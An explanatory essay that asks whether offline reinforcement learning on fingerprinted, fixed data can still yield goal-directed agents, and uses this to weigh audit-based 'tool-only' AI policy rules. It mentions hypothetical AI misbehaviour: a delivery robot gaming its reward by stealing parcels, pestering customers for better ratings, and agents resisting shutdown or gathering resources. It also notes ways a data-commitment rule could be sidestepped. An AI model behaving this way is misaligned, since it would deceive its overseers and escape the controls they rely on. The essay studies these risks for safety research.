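# Whether offline reinforcement learning on fixed data can still produce goal-directed agents

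## What offline reinforcement learning is, and why data might be fixed in advance

Offline reinforcement learning trains an AI system to act well using a fixed record of past behaviour by people or other programs. The system learns only from this record and doesn't try out actions itself during training. Engineers adopted the method because live practice is expensive and can be dangerous, for example in hospitals or on public roads. It is relevant to AI policy because of a proposal for ensuring that AI systems remain tools.

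Under the proposal, a developer fingerprints its training data before a run starts. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the whole dataset, and changing a single bit of the data would produce a different string. The developer gives the fingerprint to an outside party, who can later check the run against it, and the run may use only that dataset. All the data therefore exist before the first training step. The model cannot take an action during the run and learn from the result, because that result would be new data.

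The fingerprinting step comes from research on how outsiders might audit training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use a hash of the dataset (the fingerprint) to set both the model's random starting point and the order of the training examples, so that a developer cannot choose either one to support a false account of the training. A later scheme, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), also requires the trainer to commit to the data and the model's initial state at the start. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, because the data there is unknown in advance. That restriction is a gap for auditors, but it seems useful to someone who wants models not to learn by doing, since a developer who can fingerprint all the data beforehand is not training on fresh experience. Shavit (2023),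 in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, mentions a more direct check, on the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning. A rule based on that check would limit the training method, whereas committing to a dataset limits where the data can come from.

A tool-only restriction lets developers build systems that answer or assist but not systems that act autonomously toward goals. Aguirre (2023) argues for something close to this in *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and its chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, calls for many other forms of AI that remain human tools.

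People who share that aim have two reasons to expect that fixing the data in advance will help. First, a system uses trial and error to discover behavior that nobody showed it, including behavior nobody wanted, so without new trials it should do roughly what its teachers did. Second, if a model's actions shape the data it learns from next, training can reinforce actions for how they change the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) centers its design on removing that second possibility. Its model trains on a fixed dataset with "no on-policy feedback loop", so the effects of its outputs never become a training signal. Researchers disagree about whether live feedback is the source of the danger.

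Offline reinforcement learning gives reason to doubt that a model trained without fresh trials will stay close to the behaviour it learns from. A fingerprint of the data establishes when they came into existence but doesn't limit what they contain. They may include thousands of episodes in which people, or earlier AI agents, pursued goals, with a score for each episode. Offline reinforcement learning is designed to turn such records into behaviour that scores higher. A developer could therefore follow a rule that data be fixed in advance, and an inspector could confirm it, but the rule might still fail to achieve its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) makes the general point that verifying that a model meets a technical limit is a separate task from showing that the limit addresses the policy concern.

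### A delivery robot and its logs

Picture a wheeled robot that carries parcels from a depot to a hospital across a river. At each moment it is in some situation (its position, its battery charge, whoever is in the way) and it takes some action, such as turning left or waiting. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that selects an action for each situation. The reward is a number that the designers attach to each step: say 30 points for a delivered parcel and minus 1 for every minute on the road. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trip, so an 18-minute delivery has a return of 12. Designers often discount later rewards, in which case the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

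r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward defines what the robot should do, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put it, and the learning algorithm works out how. That division of labour is a large part of why the method worries people.

Now suppose that human operators drove the robot by remote control for a year and the company recorded every trip. The operators are the behaviour policy, meaning the people or programs that produced the logged data. If the network being trained had driven the robot instead, the trips would have been on-policy data, which is experience generated by the model at its current stage of training.

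Online reinforcement learning, in the strict sense, uses only on-policy data. The robot drives, the software updates the policy and discards the old trips, and the robot drives again. Off-policy reinforcement learning stores the old trips and reuses them, so the robot needs much less driving, though it still goes out and adds new trips. In offline reinforcement learning, the behaviour policy collects the data once, the data stays fixed during training, and the new policy drives on real streets only after training ends. The algorithm can stay almost the same. Levine and colleagues point out that anyone can turn Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, into a simple offline method by filling its store from the log and collecting no new samples.

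It is harder to classify training as offline or online over a model's lifetime than within a single run. The company might train offline, send the robot out for a month, add that month's trips to the log and train again. Some of the older literature calls this "growing" batch learning, as opposed to "pure" batch learning. Every run uses a fixed dataset, yet the sequence of runs amounts to slow learning from experience. Choi and colleagues describe a variant of the auditing protocol that handles such a sequence by having the developer commit to each new dataset in turn. A developer can also train a policy offline and then tune it on live experience. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) count this option as an attraction, because the starting policy is probably safer to deploy than a random one. A rule about committed data would have to specify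 whether it covers one run or the model's whole history.

Behavioural cloning also learns from a fixed log, and outsiders easily confuse it with offline reinforcement learning. It only imitates the operator, training a network to predict the operator's action from the situation without using the rewards.

Cloning and offline reinforcement learning can produce very different returns from the same log. Suppose the return is 30 minus the trip time in minutes. Half the operators took a fast road from the depot to the bridge (5 minutes) and then a slow one to the hospital (13 minutes), for a return of 12. The other half took a slow road to the bridge (9 minutes) and then a fast one to the hospital (6 minutes), for a return of 15. A clone whose only input is the robot's location will reproduce the operators' mixture at each fork. It will average 13.5, as they did, and take both fast roads in one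 trip out of four. A clone trained only on the better half of the trips will get 15. Offline reinforcement learning can get 19 by working backwards. The best continuation from the bridge in the log takes 6 minutes, so being at the bridge is worth 30 − 6 = 24. From the depot, the fast road to the bridge is then worth 24 − 5 = 19 and the slow road 24 − 9 = 15. The resulting policy takes the fast road both times, a trip that no operator made.

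Joining parts of different episodes in this way is called stitching. Prudencio and colleagues list it as one reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation on a fixed dataset. Another is filtering, which means selecting the good behaviour from a mixed log. Filtering is trivial in the bridge example, but it gets hard when outcomes depend partly on chance. An operator who sped through a gap in the traffic and arrived early may have been good or may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from one trip.

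Offline reinforcement learning depends on coverage, which is the extent to which the log contains the situations a good policy would meet and the actions it would take. If no operator ever tried the ferry, the robot cannot try it to find out whether it is quicker. Levine and colleagues treat exploration as outside the scope of an offline algorithm. The algorithm must instead answer "what if" questions about courses of action that differ from the ones in the data.

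This vocabulary applies to conversations as well as robots, since a conversation is also a series of situations and actions. One use Levine and colleagues suggest is a shop's chatbot that tries to persuade a visitor to buy. The log would be recorded conversations with human staff, and the reward would presumably be a sale.

### Four tests of goal-directedness

"Goal-directed" is hard to define, and the literature treats it as a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* also describes agency as a matter of degree, depending on goal-directedness, intelligence, and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). Nobody can confidently infer goals from a network's weights, so the practical approach is to look at behaviour. Bengio and colleagues suggest inferring intention statistically, when a system reliably brings about an outcome that undirected behaviour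 would almost never reach. Four more specific tests use the same idea and suit experiments on fixed data.

1. The system beats the behaviour that produced its data. The robot's average return should exceed the operators' average and, more tellingly, the best single trip in the log. Beating the average alone is weak evidence, since a clone of the better trips can do that.

2. Users can point it at a new goal. Given an address that was never a destination in the log, or a new instruction to avoid noise instead of delay, the robot should change its behaviour to match. Levine and colleagues give a kitchen example: a robot with experience of an onion-and-meat soup and a carrot-and-cucumber soup could probably learn an onion-and-carrot soup without new data.

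3. It recovers when conditions change. If the city closes the bridge, a goal-directed robot finds another crossing. A clone may have no example to copy at the barrier, and whatever it does there, getting the parcel delivered would be an accident.

4. It takes useful intermediate steps that nobody demonstrated. Stitching alone does not pass this test, because every stretch of the stitched trip was already in the log. Moving a bin out of a doorway would pass, if no operator had ever moved anything.

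The last test is the closest to what worries people about agents. Many of the behaviours they fear, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown, would be intermediate steps of this kind, useful for almost any goal.

The tests apply to the whole system people use, and the trained network may be only part of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could turn a non-agentic model into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve some goal and telling it what happened. A network that never acted during training could then be the main part of a system that passes several of the tests.

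### Three questions that are easy to merge

A car's navigation system accepts any address and finds a way round a closed road, so it passes two of the four tests, yet nobody wants to ban it. Tool-only rules are therefore meant to prevent something other than competence at reaching goals, but arguments about fixed data often confuse the two.

Can fixed data give a system competence at reaching goals? The four tests measure this and nothing else.

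Fixed data could give a system an agentic disposition, which is a standing tendency to pursue ends beyond what the user asked, such as exploiting a scoring rule or seeking resources. Suppose the robot earns the 30 points when it scans a parcel at the hospital door, and it learns to scan the parcel and drive off with it. That disposition is worrying, and it takes very little skill. Such a disposition also need not come from reward. Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks names imitation of humans, alongside reward maximisation, as a principal way in which misaligned goals could arise. If the operators cheated the scanner, a robot that faithfully imitates them will cheat it too, even though it does nothing better than they do.

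Does the training process itself reward influencing the world? This question is about the procedure, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two. Suppose the reward is a customer rating. A robot in live training might happen to pester a customer, receive a higher rating and then pester more. If the robot trains on a fixed log, its actions cannot change any rating during the run. Bengio and colleagues call a training process consequence-invariant when its objective and updates depend only on the fixed dataset and the model's prior assumptions, and never on what happens after the model is deployed. On their account, the current run does not reward attempts to manipulate future data.

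They require more than a frozen dataset. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by how well each one performs in the world, because that would manually reintroduce the feedback. The requirement also excludes reinforcement learning that rewards the model for the future outcomes it brings about. Offline reinforcement learning seems to meet the condition on frozen data but violate the one on reward. The robot cannot pester anyone while it trains, but if the operators pestered customers and got good ratings for it, the log will include those trips with high scores, and the algorithm will favour pestering.

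## What the mathematics says about doing better than the data

The calculation that found the delivery robot a 19-point route is a small case of a general procedure, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when that procedure succeeds. Its core is the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let Q(s, a) stand for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. The backup is the rule

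Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that comes next, E averages over the situations that might come next, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. An algorithm starts with arbitrary values, often zero, and applies the rule to every record in the log again and again until the values settle. The policy then takes the highest-valued action in each situation. The algorithm never has to act, because everything on the right-hand side comes either from a record or from its own current estimates.

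### Three episodes

Take a log with only three episodes in it. All the reward comes at the last step, and γ is 1.

- An agent starts at A, goes left to B, then goes down. Return: 0.
- An agent starts at A and goes right, which ends the episode. Return: 1.
- An agent starts at D, moves to B, then goes up. Return: 10.

The two episodes that began at A have an average return of 0.5. From A, a behavioural clone goes right half the time and collects 1. The other half of the time it goes left to B, where the log contains one "down" and one "up", so it averages 5 there. Its overall average is half of 1 plus half of 5, or 3. The clone does not use the rewards, and it averages six times the logged return only because it mixes the episodes at B.

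Value learning does better. Starting from zero, the estimates change as follows.

| Action | After one sweep | After two sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Down at B | 0 | 0 |
| Up at B | 10 | 10 |
| Right at A | 1 | 1 |
| Left at A | 0 | 10 |

After one sweep, going left from A still looks worthless, because the algorithm computed its value while B's value was zero. The second sweep updates it to 10. The resulting policy goes left and then up, for a return of 10. No logged episode contains that path, and the best logged return from A was 1.

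Stitching of this kind assumes the Markov property, which means that what follows from going up at B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose the reward lay behind a locked door above B, and the agent from D had been carrying a key that the log didn't record. An agent from A would go up and find the door locked, and the algorithm could not have predicted this from the log. Prudencio and colleagues note that most work in the field assumes the property holds for whatever the agent can observe, although a model with hidden information would be more accurate. This is a weakness in practice because human operators often act on things that the log doesn't record.

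### Why untried actions look too good

Suppose B also has a third action, "jump", which no logged agent ever took. A table of values could leave that entry blank, but a neural network produces a number for any input. Say it produces 14 when the true value is −5. The backup takes the largest of 0, 10 and 14, so the estimated value of B becomes 14, and so does that of going left from A. The policy goes left, jumps, and gets −5, which is worse than anything in the log.

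If the network had guessed 6, the error would have done no harm, because taking the maximum would have discarded it. The maximum drops underestimates of bad actions but selects overestimates, which are then passed back to every earlier situation. An online learner makes the same overestimate but then jumps, receives −5 and revises it. According to Prudencio and colleagues, ordinary off-policy methods often fail on a fixed log because their designers assumed that further interaction would correct such errors.

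Actions with only a few records can cause the same trouble by chance. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-step problem in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose there are ten of these poorer actions, and the log holds 990 records of the reliable action and one record of each of the ten. The chance that at least one of the ten has a recorded reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. In that case, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward will choose a poorer action and get 0.25 on average instead of 0.5, even though 99 per cent of its data comes from the better action.

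A bigger log doesn't necessarily fix this. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90 per cent of the log, yet the highest-average rule loses almost 0.3 in expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

Errors add up over many steps. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers the case where every action is truly worth zero and the logged rewards are pure noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each of ten actions has one record, the largest of the ten rewards will average about 1.5. In a task with twenty steps, each backup adds another 1.5, so the starting point appears to be worth about 30 even though every policy earns nothing on average.

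### Pessimism

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, large where the log has few relevant records and small where it has many. Researchers call this pessimism. In the one-step problem above, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

√( log(2K/δ) / 2n )

where K is the number of actions, n is the number of records of the action in question, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With eleven actions and δ set to one in a thousand, the penalty is about 0.07 for the action with 990 records and about 2.24 for an action with one. The reliable action scores 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43, a lucky loser scores 1 − 2.24 = −1.24, and the algorithm chooses correctly.

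Online algorithms often use nearly the same quantity with the opposite sign. They add a bonus to unfamiliar actions so that the agent will try them and learn how good they are. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try them during training, so it is sensible to avoid them.

Jin and colleagues point out that their pessimistic algorithm does not require the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy. In the three-episode log, agents at B went down as often as up. The learned policy always goes up, which is very different from the average logged behaviour but is still an action that some agent took. Prudencio and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that make a policy match the frequencies of logged actions from methods that only rule out actions absent from the log. Keeping a model close to the behaviour in its training data would require something like the first kind of method,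 but the theory of pessimism needs only the second.

When Levine and colleagues wrote their tutorial in 2020, they knew of no non-trivial conditions on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Jin and colleagues supplied a guarantee soon afterwards. With high probability, their pessimistic algorithm falls short of the best possible policy by at most

2 × (the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path)

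provided each penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate it corrects. The important words are "along the best policy's path". Without pessimism, part of the loss comes from errors along the learned policy's own path, and those tend to be large because the algorithm chose its actions partly for their inflated values. Pessimism pushes all the estimates down to or below what the backup should give, which removes this part of the loss. What remains is ignorance about the situations that the best policy would visit. A log can be hopelessly thin everywhere else at no cost.

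### The coverage coefficient

Rashidinejad and colleagues put a number on how well a log covers a given policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount. Let μ(s, a) be the share of such records in the log. The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number for which

d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

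in every situation and for every action. The three-episode log has five records, each a fifth of the total. Leaving discounting aside, the policy "left, then up" spends half its time on each of its two steps, so its coefficient is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. If "up at B" had made up only one record in a thousand, the coefficient would be 500. For a policy that jumps at B it is infinite. A value of 1 means that the logged behaviour and the policy are identical.

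For one-step problems, the pessimistic algorithm falls short of a policy with coefficient C by at most something of order √(C/N), where N is the number of records and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Raising C from 2.5 to 250 therefore means collecting a hundred times as many records for the same accuracy. With many steps the shortfall from the best policy is of order

√( S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

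where S is the number of situations and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, unless C is very close to 1, no algorithm can improve on this much except in its dependence on the horizon.

Most of their results compare the learned policy with the best policy, but they note that the analysis works for any comparison policy. The learned policy will do nearly as well as any policy the log covers, and the log can cover a policy's individual steps even if no episode contains the whole sequence. In the three-episode log, no episode goes left and then up, but the log covers that policy well because it contains both steps. A system trained on a fixed record is therefore not limited to doing what its teachers did.

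Older guarantees required a coefficient to stay small for every possible policy, including terrible ones, and a single untried action makes that coefficient infinite. The newer condition applies only to the policy being matched, so a developer who wants one kind of competence needs good records only of the steps it involves.

The results also show that offline reinforcement learning is worthwhile mainly on mixed logs, where good decisions are present but in the minority. In one-step problems where the best action accounts for more than half the log, copying the most common action gives an error that shrinks exponentially as the log grows, much faster than with pessimism. When the best action accounts for less than half, copying fails completely but pessimism still works. Imitation is therefore largely sufficient when the log consists of expert demonstrations.

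### When the number of situations is too large

The formula above contains S, the number of distinct situations. For a robot with a camera, which will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice, S is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Any useful method has to generalise from the situations in the log to similar ones, and the theoretical guarantees for this are much weaker.

Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism works however many situations there are, if the rewards and the way one situation leads to the next are both linear in a set of features. The features are d numbers that describe each situation and action. If the log covers the best policy well, the shortfall is of order d^(3/2) · H² / √K, again without logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of logged episodes.

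Coverage in this setting applies to features. This matters for the fourth test of goal-directedness, which is whether an agent takes a useful intermediate step that nobody demonstrated. In a plain table, moving a bin out of a doorway has no records, so its coverage coefficient is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. If the features of moving a bin are a combination of the features of pushing a trolley and opening a door, the log may still cover it. The guarantee then depends on whether the features capture how bins behave, which counting records cannot establish.

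Under a weaker assumption about the features, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume only that the value of every policy is linear in the features, though they also let the data cover all the features as evenly as is mathematically possible. Although these two conditions make learning easy in ordinary prediction problems, the paper shows that for sequences of decisions any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H records just to estimate how good a given policy is, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With ten features and twenty steps, that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion records.

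This happens because small errors grow with each backup. An error that increases by half at every step is over 3,000 times larger after twenty steps. The examples in the proof have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d times H. The result also extends from evaluating policies to finding good ones. If an agent must choose at the start between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, it can't choose well without knowing what the hard problem is worth.

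Offline learning can be hard even when the log covers all the situations, which is a stronger condition than covering all the features. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They assume that the log covers every situation and action that any policy could reach, with a coefficient of at most 16, and that the algorithm has a list of just two candidate value functions, which between them include the right one for every policy. Under these assumptions, any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations. This growth is not exponential, but with camera images or conversations there are too many situations to count.

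The difficulty in their construction comes from records of situations that no policy could ever reach, which create misleading correlations with the situations that matter. It is roughly as if the delivery robot's log also included trips on a test track that looks like the city but behaves differently. Real logs come from agents that did reach the places they recorded, so Foster and colleagues also prove a second version for logs that actual policies produced. In that version, the number of records must grow either polynomially with the number of situations or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon.

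Both sets of lower bounds concern worst cases. They show that good coverage and a network able to represent the right values do not together guarantee success, but they do not establish how often real problems resemble the constructed ones. Wang and colleagues say that either data close to what the evaluated policy would do or stronger assumptions about representation could avoid the problem.

The standard stronger assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the Bellman backup to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. This is awkward to rely on because adding a single function to the set of representable functions can break it, so a larger network may satisfy it less well than a smaller one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) aims to avoid assuming either completeness or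 coverage of all policies. Foster and colleagues' proof implies that any such positive result must assume the algorithm can represent something more than the value functions.

### What live feedback would add

Coverage is the main limit on doing better than the data, and live feedback matters mainly as a way to improve coverage, but two results don't fit this account.

Levine and colleagues analyse imitation learning when the log labels every situation with the correct action. If the learner errs with probability ε in familiar situations, the best general bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also act, visit new situations and receive correct labels there, the bound grows only as Hε. For a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound falls from about ten mistakes per episode to about one in ten episodes. The gap arises because a single mistake can take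 the learner that only imitates the log into an unfamiliar situation, where it hasn't been trained to recover. This is still a coverage problem, since the log lacks the situations that follow from the learner's own mistakes, but nobody can know before training which mistakes those will be. A developer with a fixed dataset would have to include many mistakes and recoveries in advance.

Foster and colleagues construct a case where offline learning fails even though the data are assumed to cover everything reachable. Under the same conditions, a learner that could restart from the logged situations and try actions there would succeed, so the offline learner fails for lack of interaction. Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap between online and offline learning can be arbitrarily large, even with a small, fixed number of features.

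Interaction does not always solve the problem either. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that an agent that can experiment online may still need exponentially many trials when it knows only that the best values are linear in its features. Some of the difficulty of offline learning therefore comes from long sequences of decisions in general.

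Under a rule about committed data, a system can still outperform everyone who contributed to the log, within what the log covers and if its network can represent the problem well enough. The only condition that Jin and colleagues' guarantee places on the log's source is that the records come from the same environment. It explicitly allows the data collector to have been improving its own behaviour by online reinforcement learning throughout. A second model could therefore train on a fingerprinted record of everything such an agent tried, and benefit from the exploration that the rule was supposed to prevent.

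These theorems take the reward as given and measure success by it, so they don't establish what dispositions a trained system will have. Suppose the delivery robot scores highest by scanning a parcel and driving off with it. If the log covers that trick, the theorems guarantee a policy that scores about as well as the best version of it. The same guarantee would apply to honest deliveries if those scored higher. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained system goes on to pursue such ends where the log offers no guidance, and whether a penalty on the unfamiliar makes that less likely.

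## Experiments with value-learning agents in games and robotics

The theorems apply to tables of values, linear features and worst cases. Practical agents use large neural networks, which mostly lack guarantees, so only experiments can show how far such agents get beyond their data. An agent that learns from a fixed log must keep invented values, like the 14 for "jump" in the three-episode log, out of its calculations. Most of the experiments below use either conservative Q-learning, which pushes such values down, or implicit Q-learning, which never computes them.

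### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to ordinary value learning. The network is adjusted to minimise

α · ( E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, a*) ] ) + ½ · E[ ( Q(s, a*) − y )² ]

Here E is the average over the records in the log, a* is the action logged in situation s, and α is the penalty weight. The target y is the Bellman backup value, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), computed from the previous round of estimates.

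The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, and the part in brackets is the penalty. The log-sum-exp expression in the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, tried or untried, so minimising it lowers the highest values. The subtracted term raises the values of logged actions. If an untried action has a high value, the log-sum-exp expression lowers it and the subtracted term does not raise it, because the action is not in the log.

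At situation B, the log contains one "down" worth 0 and one "up" worth 10, and the network estimates 14 for "jump". The smooth maximum of these values is 14.02, so nearly all the downward pressure falls on "jump". Once the value of "jump" is well below 10, the values of "up" and "down" settle where the penalty balances the squared error. With α at 1, they settle at about 9 and 1 instead of 10 and 0, so the agent correctly goes up.

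With α at 5, the gap between "up" and "down" shrinks from 8 to about 2, because a heavy penalty pulls the agent back towards the average logged behaviour. Kumar and colleagues prove that a version of their method maximises return minus α times a measure of distance from that behaviour:

Σₐ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s) / b(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a and b(a|s) is the share of logged agents that took it. At B, copying the log costs 0, always going up costs 1, and jumping costs infinitely much. The penalty discourages departures from the average, but the agent can still depart from it if the return is high enough and the log contains the action.

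### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an action that the log doesn't contain. They train two networks, one for the value Q(s, a) of an action and one for the value V(s) of a situation. The loss for V is

E[ |τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )² ]

where the actions all come from the log, 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and τ is a number between 0.5 and 1. This is a lopsided squared error. It has weight τ when the logged action is better than V(s) and weight 1 − τ when it is worse, so a τ near 1 pulls V(s) up towards the best logged action. At B, where the logged actions are worth 0 and 10 and are equally common, V settles at exactly 10τ. That gives the plain average of 5 when τ is 0.5, and 9 when τ is 0.9.

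The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error:

E[ ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a) )² ]

V(s′) replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman backup, and neither loss uses a value for "jump". With τ at 0.9, going left from A is worth 9 and going right is worth 1, so the algorithm has stitched the two episodes together.

Kostrikov and colleagues use two networks to keep lucky outcomes from distorting the value estimates. A single network trained with the lopsided loss would favour high outcomes whatever caused them, even if an operator had just happened to meet a gap in the traffic. Training Q with an ordinary squared error averages over chance, so the lopsided loss then selects only among actions. The algorithm gets its final policy by cloning the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β · (Q − V)). If β is 0, this is plain cloning, and if β is large, the policy copies only the best logged action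 in each situation.

### Simulated robots

Both papers test their algorithms on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. Its ant-maze tasks are the clearest test of stitching. A four-legged robot must walk from a start to a goal, and the logs for the medium and large mazes contain few or no good routes between the two. Kostrikov and colleagues report these normalised scores:

| Task | Clone | Clone of the best 10% | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
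|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 54.6 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Medium maze ("play" log) | 0.0 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Large maze ("play" log) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large maze ("diverse" log) | 0.0 | 6.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Nine walking and running tasks, total | 466.7 | 666.2 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| Three kitchen tasks, total | 154.5 | – | 144.6 | 159.8 |

In the larger mazes, the value-learning agents complete routes that few or no logged episodes cover from start to finish. This meets the strong form of the first test of goal-directedness, which requires an agent to outperform the best of its data, not just the average. On the walking and running tasks, where many logged episodes are close to optimal, an agent trained to imitate the best tenth of them does nearly as well as either algorithm.

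Experiments with mixed logs also show how much of the gain can come from filtering out poor behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues mixed expert and random episodes for a simulated walker, a policy trained to imitate all of them scored 0.7, while conservative Q-learning scored 91.1. A policy trained to imitate only the expert episodes scored 125.7. Conservative Q-learning therefore did far better than the average behaviour in the data and recovered much of the expert's skill, but did not exceed it.

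On the kitchen tasks, which use human demonstrations, the evidence that value learning beats imitation is weaker than it first looked. Kumar and colleagues reported that conservative Q-learning was the only method to beat behavioral cloning there, but cloning scored a total of 115 in their experiments. In Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison, cloning scored 154.5, higher than conservative Q-learning's 144.6. A small gain over imitation can simply mean that the imitation baseline was poor.

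Small engineering choices also affect performance. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed one detail of implicit Q-learning at a time and found five changes that each cut the algorithm's total score by 14 to 17 per cent. These included using a different learning rate and not rescaling rewards.

These results are old for the field, but researchers are still refining the same approach on the same benchmark. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step backup with one that uses longer stretches of each logged episode. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the logged behaviour, which reduces the excess pessimism of earlier conservative methods. The paper reports that the method consistently outperforms one-step methods on D4RL and is guaranteed to do at least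 as well as the behaviour policy.

### Forty Atari games

Robot simulators describe a situation in a few dozen numbers, whereas Atari games show a screen of pixels. Offline Atari experiments usually use DQN-Replay, a public record of everything that online agents did while learning each game. Those agents used DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network.

Kumar and colleagues found that pessimism helped most when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the recorded data for the game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012, while the better of two methods without the penalty scored 384. With 10 per cent of the data, its lead narrowed, and it lost the lead on two of the five games. On one of those two games, Asterix, its score fell from 592 to 156 when it had ten times as much data, so more data doesn't always improve performance.

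*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained one network on 40 games at once. In the harder version of the experiment, the data held only the first fifth of each DQN agent's experience, a total of 400 million steps, from before the agents had become good. Scores are percentages of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games. The logged play averaged 51 per cent, and the Q-learning agent reached 77.8 per cent. A larger network reached 30.6 per cent using return-conditioned imitation, which copies logged actions but also takes the desired score as an input. On the complete data, where the logged play averaged 93.5 per cent, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 114.1 per cent for Q-learning and 111.8 per cent for imitation.

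The agent therefore beat the average of its data in both versions, but the paper doesn't show that it beat the best of its data. The data covers an agent's whole training, including its weak early play, so that agent probably finished well above the data's average. An offline learner could beat that average just by playing like the later episodes. The main experiments also used a single random seed, because repeating them would have cost too much.

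The paper's more durable finding is that conservative Q-learning can improve as networks grow, whereas in earlier work it had stopped improving or got worse. The improvement came with a different type of network, normalised features, and a loss for predicting a distribution of returns instead of a single number. Replacing only the loss raised the median score of one large network from 59.5 to 98.9 per cent. Removing the pessimism penalty badly hurt average performance, so larger networks still needed it.

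### StarCraft and Pokémon, from human logs

The original logs for two other large experiments came from people who had played the games for their own reasons, so nobody had to run a learning agent to create them.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu et al., 2023) used recordings of human matches in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players manage an economy and an army and see only part of the map. It compared cloning with offline versions of several reinforcement learning methods. The best agents won 90 per cent of games against an earlier clone of human play from the AlphaStar project. This is a clear improvement on earlier imitation, but it doesn't establish that the agents surpassed the best humans in the recordings, because their opponent was an agent trained to copy human games.

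Grigsby and colleagues (2025) tested their agents against people in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. They took spectators' records of more than a decade of online battles and reconstructed what each player could see. They trained networks on this data by imitation and by offline reinforcement learning, then tuned them on battles that their own agents had played. The best agents played anonymously online and ranked within the top 10 per cent of active players, but this doesn't show that they were better than the strongest people in the data.

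The self-play battles make this an example of the "growing" batch learning that a rule limited to single runs would allow.

### One log, many goals

The agents described so far each pursue one score per game or task. The second test of goal-directedness is whether a user can redirect an agent to a new goal. The direct evidence comes from offline goal-conditioned learning, in which the policy takes the current situation and a goal as inputs and is trained for every goal on the same logged data.

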